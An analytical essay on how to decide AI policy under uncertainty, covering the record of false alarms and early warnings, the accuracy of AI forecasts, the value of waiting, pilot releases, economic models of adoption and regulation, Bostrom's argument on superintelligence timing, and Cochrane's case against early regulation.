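The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined 14 hazards that governments did not act on in time despite early warnings. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals then common in fridges and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer.

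The agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and the people who bear them know it, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. The owner of an asbestos factory in 1900 could have worked out the price of better ventilation, but nobody could have named the workers who would die without it. Five cases in the second volume, published in 2013, show the benefits of responding quickly, according to a summary on PreventionWeb.

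Critics of precaution reply that governments also act on warnings that prove false. The agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples while preparing the first volume, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few earlier works.

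Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real. Acid rain, for instance, damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The rest were mainly alarms that led to no regulation, cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks, and trade-offs between two risks.

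All four genuine false alarms occurred in the United States. Regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, were reluctant to allow food irradiation, and planned for extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. In 1976, the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

The swine flu decision was reasonable on the evidence available. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey had caught a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one had died. Every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic, and in 1957 most of the vaccine had come too late. The vaccination programme's $135 million budget was small compared with the $3.9 billion cost of the 1968 pandemic. But the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

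One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials rejected the idea because they thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once those signs appeared.

Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is stronger than their review supports. Critics complain about costly rules against both minor and imaginary risks, but the review's definition of a false alarm covers only imaginary ones. The review also counts every unsettled case against the critics. False alarms make up 5 per cent of the whole list, but 12 per cent if we count only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks.

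A false alarm can also do harm when no regulator acts on it. Hansen and Tickner exclude the mistaken claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of the controversy. Public discussion of a new technology could likewise spread a harmful false alarm, even if no regulation follows.

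### Why remembered cases mislead

Neither collection of cases is a random sample. The European Environment Agency chose hazards that had proved real, then looked back for early warnings about them. Its critics started with warnings that seemed to have been wrong, as John Cochrane does in his list of failed alarms.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that someone warned about 60 of the harmful ones and 180 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that warnings preceded 60 per cent of them, while a critic who collects false alarms can find up to 180. A policymaker who hears a new warning needs to know how often warnings are right, which here is 60 times out of 240, or 25 per cent. Neither collection is enough to work that out, because it requires a count of all the warnings, including those that people have since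 forgotten.

Successful warnings also distort the record. Vanston observes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. If an engineer says a bridge is unsafe and the council repairs it, the bridge stays up, and a casual observer may conclude that the engineer was wrong.

Researchers can sometimes judge whether a precaution worked by looking at people who did not take it. About 160 million Americans never had the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and no epidemic spread among them, so vaccination can hardly be what prevented one. This comparison is impossible when everyone takes the precaution.

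### Forecasts of what AI can do

AI forecasts avoid some of these problems if the forecasters answer precise questions and someone keeps all the answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, either experts in the relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the average probability that each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

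| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But both overestimated climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

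Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the formulas, because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel that began with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.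 The error was large, although one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

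Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

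Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He attributes this partly to treating benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. At a steady rate of progress, a score that has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent is more likely to double later from 10 to 20 per cent than to rise by two points from 10 to 12.

Some forecasters expected about the right amount of progress, or too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. On a test of very hard mathematics, their median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. They guessed slightly too high on one coding test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The scenario *AI 2027*, written in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*,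 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first put real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades famous predictions, found that only one of the five that had come due by September 2026 was correct (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects for fame, and famous predictions are rarely moderate. Panels of forecasters, by contrast, mostly underestimated the outcomes of the questions they answered in advance.

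The size of the error also depends on the task. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) checked ten predictions its author had made in January. AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, although the January prediction gave that only a 20 per cent chance by the end of the year. The article also warns that tasks which are easy to specify, and so easy to score, tend to be easier for AI.

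### Forecasts of what AI will do to society

A forecaster may be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about its effects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this prediction as a miss. For it to come true, software had to read scans well, but hospitals, regulators and patients also had to accept the software in place of doctors.

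The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey underestimated some outcomes and overestimated others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on such questions partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

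Other social forecasts have done better. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This second result is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds, because a forecast of "no large change yet" is usually right and will not help anyone recognise the year in which the change arrives.

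The forecasts that matter most for policy cannot yet be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel in mid-2026 gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

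Forecasters' past accuracy is little help in deciding whom to believe about long-term risks. In the 2022 tournament, the people who made the best short-term forecasts were about as worried about long-term dangers as the others.

### Which early judgements are good enough to use?

People can sometimes test a judgement about how a technology causes its effects before the technology spreads. Chemists knew in the 1970s that chlorine destroys ozone, years before anyone reported the ozone hole in 1985. *Late lessons* can't show how often such judgements are right, because the agency chose its cases, but a laboratory test doesn't depend on which cases people remember. Mechanisms that depend on people's choices are harder to test, as the case of the radiologists shows. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann distrusts speculation about new technologies that relies on a long chain of such steps.

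Forecasters have predicted the direction of change well where there was already a trend. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster correctly expected all five benchmark scores, revenue and public concern to rise. Nobody has a comparable trend for AI's net effect on jobs, and economists disagree about whether it will be positive or negative.

Estimates of size are much less accurate, but a rough estimate can be enough. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to cost €100 million and prevent €500 million of harm. If the cost turns out twice as high and the benefit half as large, the rule still has a net benefit of €50 million. If the expected benefit were €150 million, the same errors would produce a net loss of €125 million, so the regulator would need better estimates.

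Predictions of when something will happen deserve the least trust. The AI researchers' median forecast for mathematics was decades too late, while Hinton's forecast for radiologists was too early. If a law is set to start in 2035 because experts expect some capability then, it could take effect years after the capability arrives. A law that starts when AI reaches the capability avoids this problem.

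AI may soon improve forecasting. Specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if something else happened first, among the remaining challenges. Policymakers need these most, because they want to know how much harm a safety test would prevent. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, since a government that adopts the test can't observe the same year without it.

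## When does waiting for information pay?

Better forecasts and direct evidence of AI's effects may arrive in a year or two. Whether to put off a decision until then depends on what the evidence could change and what would be lost by waiting. The couple planning the wedding lunch can work out both. Their best choice today is to hire the marquee for $400. If they could know the weather before deciding, they would hire it only if it was going to rain, which has a 30 per cent chance, so their average cost would be $120. Knowing the weather is therefore worth $280 to them, and they should pay the marquee firm up to that amount to hold a marquee until the day.

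### When evidence is free

The value of information is the expected value of choosing with the information minus the expected value of choosing without it. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

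Suppose a government must decide whether to release an AI system that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 30 per cent chance of being harmful and bringing a loss of 200. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, slightly better than never releasing it.

Now suppose a free test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of harmful systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. The cases without an alarm contribute 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 44 to the expected value, and the cases with an alarm contribute 0.14 × 100 − 0.24 × 200 = −34. A government that ignores the test and releases the system either way gets 44 − 34 = 10. One that releases the system only if there is no alarm gets 44. Good's proof generalises this. Someone who sees the result before choosing can still make the choice they would have made without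 it, so a free test cannot leave them worse off on average.

Waiting for information gains nothing if no result would change the choice. If the test raised an alarm for 32 per cent of harmful systems and 30 per cent of safe ones, the government would still do better to release the system after an alarm, so the test would be worthless for this decision.

Ahmed and Salow list the theorem's conditions in *Don't Look Now*. Gathering the evidence must use up no money, time or opportunities, and it must not affect the events on which the outcome depends. The chooser must also maximise expected value and update beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. Any of these conditions can fail in AI policy. For example, a test that gives an AI system access to the internet could cause the harm the testers are looking for. A year's wait also fails the first condition if people go without AI's benefits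 in the meantime.

Ahmed and Salow note that Good himself later worried that the theorem might fail under deep uncertainty, when people use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a cautious person judges bets by the lowest probability of winning, and can pay $1 for a ticket that returns $3 if a hidden coin has landed heads. The chance is 50 per cent, so the ticket is a good buy. Someone then draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and offers to say whether the results "match" (heads with red, or tails with blue). If they match, the chance of heads equals the share of red balls, and if they don't, it equals the share of blue balls. Either share could be anything, so either answer would make the cautious person refuse a good bet, and they would rather not hear it.

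Cases like this are contrived and give no general reason to turn down evidence about AI, but they do mean that Good's proof doesn't cover every choice under deep uncertainty. Where the proof applies, it supports doing cheap research and reading existing evidence, which Good treated as another free observation. It doesn't show whether evidence is worth delaying a decision to get.

### The value of keeping a choice open

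Suppose there is no test, but the government will learn in a year whether the system is safe. Results that arrive a year later count for 0.9 of their value today. If the government waits, it will release the system only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, compared with 10 for releasing it now. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 7, but the government avoids an expected loss of 60. If the government would instead learn nothing during the year, it would face the same gamble a year later, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

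Two papers published in 1974 brought this reasoning into cost-benefit analysis. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people would later learn more about the value of preserving it. Because a developer can build later but nobody can restore the area once it is built on, an analysis that treats the choice as now or never makes building look better than it is. Arrow and Fisher called the value this analysis leaves out quasi-option value, and in the AI example it is 63 − 9 = 54. In the other paper, Claude Henry showed that an analyst who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. The average in the AI example is 10, so that analyst would release the system at once.

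The argument for waiting holds even without a dislike of risk. The government in the example cares only about expected value, and it prefers to wait because waiting lets it avoid the bad outcome while keeping most of the good one.

Waiting can be the worse choice, even when it reveals the truth. If the chance of harm were 3 per cent, releasing the system now would be worth 91 and waiting would be worth 87.3. The two options are equally good when the chance of harm is just under 5 per cent.

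### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The figure of 63 rests on the assumption that people can learn the truth while nobody uses the system. Collingridge pointed out that many effects of a technology do not exist until people use it. If people can learn the truth only by using the system, waiting a year provides no information and is worth 9.

The government could instead release the system to one-tenth of users. This partial release is irreversible and has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the pilot shows whether the system is safe, the government can release it to the other nine-tenths a year later only if it is. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 56.7, which brings the total to 57.7.

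| | Truth emerges with time | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 63 | 9 |
| Pilot with one-tenth of users | 57.7 | 57.7 |

So the choice between waiting and a pilot depends on whether people will learn the truth over time without using the AI. If they will, the pilot is only slightly worse than waiting, but if they have to use it to learn, the pilot is far better. A government should therefore choose the pilot unless it is more than 90 per cent confident that the truth will emerge without use.

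The pilot looks this good partly because we assumed that a system with a tenth of the users does a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a system that could help one user make a biological weapon. If a harmful system would do the full 200 of damage even in a pilot, the pilot is worth only 3.7, which is less than waiting and learning nothing.

AI companies often favour learning by doing. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who expects serious risks but believes the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn". Researchers can study some risks in a laboratory first, such as whether a model can write working cyberattacks. But they can hardly discover how AI affects junior staff in a law firm until some firm uses it. Some harms may become visible only after years of wide use.

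Companies that buy AI face the same three options. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, models a company that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. A pilot beats waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Faster progress in AI can also give a company reason to wait, because a system installed today may capture only part of the later improvement. Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from AI this year, installation costs $12 million, and the bank considers only this year and next, valuing each dollar next year at 90 cents. If next year's models are twice as useful, installing now beats waiting as long as the system captures at least about 2 per cent of the improvement. If they are three times as useful, it must capture more than half.

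### How fast should society adopt AI?

Economists have built these ideas into models of a whole economy, and they reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of them cannot switch back.

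Every year without a disaster makes people more optimistic. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if one is, it strikes at a rate of about 10 per cent a year. After ten years without one, they put the chance at 14 per cent, and after twenty, at 5 per cent. A sector should switch to the technology once this year's gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first. Adoption is slow at first and usually speeds up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

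Surprisingly, faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the new technology is 10 per cent better than the old one today, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, and the yearly damage in a stuck sector is three times its output. Under the model's formula, the sector should wait about 22 years if the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, and about 35 years if it improves by 4.8 per cent a year.

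Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. First, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, when output grows at almost the rate at which it is discounted, nearly all of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of some years loses little of it. The result holds only if damages are large, and in the first years faster improvement can instead speed up adoption.

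Without regulation, companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting in sectors where it is profitable but dangerous. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

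The model's weak point is its assumption that society finds out about a coming disaster equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. But one of their examples of irreversible harm is language models in secondary schools, where teachers might be unable to remove the tools after it became clear that they damaged learning. Some schools would have to use the tools before anyone could discover that damage.

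The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption so that people learn about the harms through adoption. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, he found that learning about AI's social costs can justify faster adoption if people can reverse it. The same is true in the earlier example. Suppose that people learn only through use, but the government can now withdraw a harmful system after a year, when it has done 20 of damage instead of 200. Releasing it to everyone is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than a pilot (63.1). If the government waited a year first, people would learn nothing and face the same gamble later, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 64 = 57.6.

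Gans's result holds only to the extent that people can reverse course. A hospital can cancel a subscription to diagnostic software, at least while its staff still know how to work without it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A system that could be withdrawn in its first year may also be too entrenched to withdraw by its fifth.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a regulator can require a trial before full release. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but it exposes more people to harm. If a trial needs a million users to be certain to do so, one setting of their formula gives a trial of 10,000 users a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information and a trial of 250,000 a 50 per cent chance.

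Trials like this already exist. In 2015 the British financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people found it implausible that an AI company would restrict a release to learn about its risks. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model, in a release called Project Glasswing.

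Two assumptions make trials more attractive in this model than they may be in practice. The first is that harm to bystanders rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial cannot cause a catastrophe. The second is that the harm people see in the short run equals, on average, the harm in the long run. Some effects of AI, such as the loss of skills among people who stop practising them, probably start small and grow, so a one-year trial would understate them.

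### Limits when the developer knows more

A regulator also has to consider that the developer may conceal what it learns. In the running example, suppose the developer would bear only 50 of the 200 in damage. It would then want to go ahead if the chance of harm was below 67 per cent, whereas society should stop at 33 per cent. If the developer estimates from its private evidence that the chance is 50 per cent, it will carry on and has no reason to tell anyone.

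Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer might learn and however quickly. Their answer is a fixed fee for starting, no further tax as development continues, and a hard limit on how far development can go. Below the limit, the developer is free to react to bad news. The regulator has no reason to interfere, because if even the developer wants to stop, society must want to stop too. The limit is for cases where the developer remains just optimistic enough to continue when society would not.

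A tax that rises steadily with development lacks this protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a stream of slightly reassuring evidence could keep the developer just willing to continue, and that the possible loss to society then has no upper bound. This could easily happen if the harms are rare and extreme, since each year without a pandemic or a market crash makes the developer a little more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also becomes more confident after years without a disaster, but that planner bears the full loss if it is wrong.

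Because the policy guards against the worst case, it can, like maximin, give up large benefits to avoid an unlikely loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo reduce this problem by letting the regulator move the limit as it learns. But the regulator can act only on what it knows, so one without expert staff would have little basis for moving the limit. Someone must also decide how to measure the "level" of an AI system, which is just a number in the model.

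In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting and learning by doing. The developer learns both as time passes and as it scales up a technology, and it can never scale back down. In this setting, the best guaranteed result comes from a speed limit, which caps how far the developer can scale up in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A developer with private reasons for caution may go slower than the cap, and society gains when it does.

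Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that an adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will still want to carry out later, even if nothing binds it to do so. This matters in practice because people easily abandon promises that have become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. However, the model has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals in countries without a speed limit.

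Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, and call these "important questions for democratic deliberation". They are unsure whether AI warrants any limit yet. In hindsight, they judge the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is a good argument for learning by doing, but the first is weaker, because the absence of harm does not prove that the risk was small.

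### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could prevent many such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so anyone who proposes a delay should take those deaths into account. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

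His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 97 per cent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Waiting might reduce the risk, so neither figure shows that it is worth taking today.

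Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
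| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The second row shows how the trade-off works. People in the model have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 per cent die each year. A year's work cuts the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20 per cent, that raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative improvement of 2.5 per cent. This gain roughly cancels the deaths, so the best wait is short. If the risk is 50 per cent, the chance of success rises from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative improvement of 10 per cent, and waiting is clearly better. Each wait listed in this row ends when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

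As in the government's example, a delay has no value if nothing improves during it. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes low. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but useful. The results also depend on the discount rate, which sets how much the distant future counts. At 3 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is never to launch if the risk stays at 50 per cent.

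Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours getting to that point quickly and pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule that allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and delays it if the system keeps failing. That plan requires a developer or government that is willing to stop when it has a working system.

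The people harmed by delay differ from those who bear the risk of an early launch. Someone who is old or ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Yet the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*), and worries more about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

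The most important restriction is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Future generations would lose little if superintelligence arrived 50 years later, but they would never exist if it killed everyone, and Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays could be justified for their sake. He leaves that analysis out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and says his results do not imply any particular policy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration anyway. The paper does establish that people alive now would lose a lot from delay if superintelligence can greatly extend lives. But nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and how long to wait depends heavily on that rate.

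### Rules can be hard to undo too

Option value is usually a reason not to deploy a technology too early, but it is equally a reason not to ban one. In the running example, a permanent ban is worth 0 and gives up the 63 that the government could gain by waiting to learn the truth. A one-year moratorium keeps the option to deploy later only if the government can actually lift it.

Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. A 10 per cent chance of this lowers the value of waiting from 63 to 56.7, slightly less than the pilot's 57.7. But the pilot could also turn into a full release before the results arrive. A 10 per cent chance of that lowers its value to 52.9, which makes the moratorium the better choice again. A government choosing between them needs to judge whether it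 could more reliably end a moratorium or keep a pilot from expanding.

*Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) draws on work that supports both kinds of flexibility. It cites Sunstein's argument that when harm may be catastrophic and irreversible, it is worth paying to keep policy options open while people learn. It also cites Viscusi and colleagues, who found that precautions can increase the danger by preventing people from learning through trial and error. Viscusi and colleagues recommend small, gradual investments where the effects may be irreversible, which is close to the case for a pilot.

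One drawback of keeping a rule flexible is that the people it affects may also decide to wait. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) study a government that wants a company to invest early, while the company would rather see next year's policy first. Their examples are environmental subsidies and research incentives, not AI. In a simple case, the government would like to promise a subsidy of 8 if money is cheap next year and nothing if it is expensive. But the company could then wait and invest only if it got the subsidy. To prevent this, the government promises 5 if money is cheap and 3 if it is expensive. The average subsidy is still 4, but the average cost to the government rises from 4 to 5.5.

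An AI regulator could face the same problem. If the regulator might change its rules at any time, a hospital has reason to delay buying diagnostic software that new rules could forbid. Reviewing the rules only every three years would give the regulator less flexibility, but the hospital would know how long it could rely on them.

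## What are the arguments for holding off?

A pilot or a short delay is useful only if a government can learn what a technology does and then act sensibly on the results. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that governments can steer AI while nobody understands its effects. He would let people use it and deal with problems as they appear.

### Steering what nobody understands

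Cochrane set out this view in a 2024 essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy. He quotes Acemoglu, who wanted more democratic input into innovation policy and warned that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane accepts the warning but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can foresee the consequences, regulators can't prevent them.

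Cochrane expects AI to bring radical changes, "most for the better but not all", and relies on competition to correct mistakes that nobody predicted. For example, if a school buys tutoring software that doesn't work, it can switch to another product even if no official foresaw the problem. He also trusts the press, universities and civil society to find problems and help fix them.

On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane applied an economist's usual test for regulation to the July 2026 statement. Anyone who proposes a rule should identify a market failure, show how the rule would correct it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He thinks the signatories did none of this. He says that Orville Wright didn't have to ask a regulator how to set his flaps, and that flying became safer as people found problems and fixed them. Basharzad (2026) builds on Cochrane's case in *We Need to Do Nothing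 About AI* and wants governments to do nothing until there is "clear evidence of widespread economic harm".

Both argue mainly against commitment. Cochrane also doubts that more research would help, since economists already produce a great many papers on AI and nobody can yet know the answers to many of their questions. He compares these papers to attempts to estimate how climate change will affect the economy in 100 years. That is a fair criticism of long-range forecasts, but it doesn't apply to studies of how AI has already affected hiring.

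If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the developer bears little of the harm. Economists call this an externality, a standard kind of market failure. But when a cheaper technology replaces some workers, most economists would not call that a market failure, even though the workers lose out. Job displacement is the only risk that the July statement names, so Cochrane's objection is stronger against the statement than against safety tests for AI models.

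Competition also works best when people can reverse their mistakes, but a better product does not remove a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

Cochrane himself forecasts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, partly because companies that produce more cheaply also sell more. When automated looms spread in Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers lost wages, but cloth became cheap and textile employment grew dramatically. This argument from history is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can also predict that some workers will lose wages as the weavers did, and can discuss how to help them before it happens.

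### Is AI missing from the statistics?

Cochrane says that AI shows up everywhere except in the statistics on productivity and the labour force. He points to American unemployment of 4.1 per cent and plentiful job openings. He is still mostly right about national totals. Federal Reserve staff judged this year that AI's effect on productivity growth was small so far. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee adds that software job adverts are up, real median income is rising, and companies that adopt AI are adding workers faster than those that don't. The hiring comparison is weak evidence, because companies may both adopt AI and hire people because they are already doing well, while their rivals shrink.

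The figures for young workers are less reassuring. The podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, asked Cochrane about Stanford research that found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane called it a "little statistic" and suggested that graduate hiring always has ups and downs and that many degrees prepare people badly for work. A few weeks later, on 12 August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of the study with more data. The researchers still found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 per cent.

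A change of this size can easily go unnoticed in national figures. Suppose that two in every 100 workers are young people in exposed jobs, and that 19 per cent of them lose their jobs. If half of those find other work, unemployment rises from 4.1 per cent to about 4.3 per cent, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation.

The gap does not prove that AI is the cause. Basharzad blames higher payroll taxes and minimum wages for youth unemployment in Britain, where more than a million people aged 16 to 24 are not in work, education or training. But these policies make young people more expensive to hire in every occupation, so they would not by themselves explain why young Americans did worse in the jobs most exposed to AI. A slump in the technology industry might explain that difference.

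Cochrane's claim was about right for the whole economy but too dismissive of the evidence on young workers. A 19 per cent gap in one age group would not justify action by Basharzad's standard, because the harm is not widespread. Cochrane does not say what figure would change his mind, and without a threshold, people who agree to wait for evidence can disagree indefinitely about whether they have enough.

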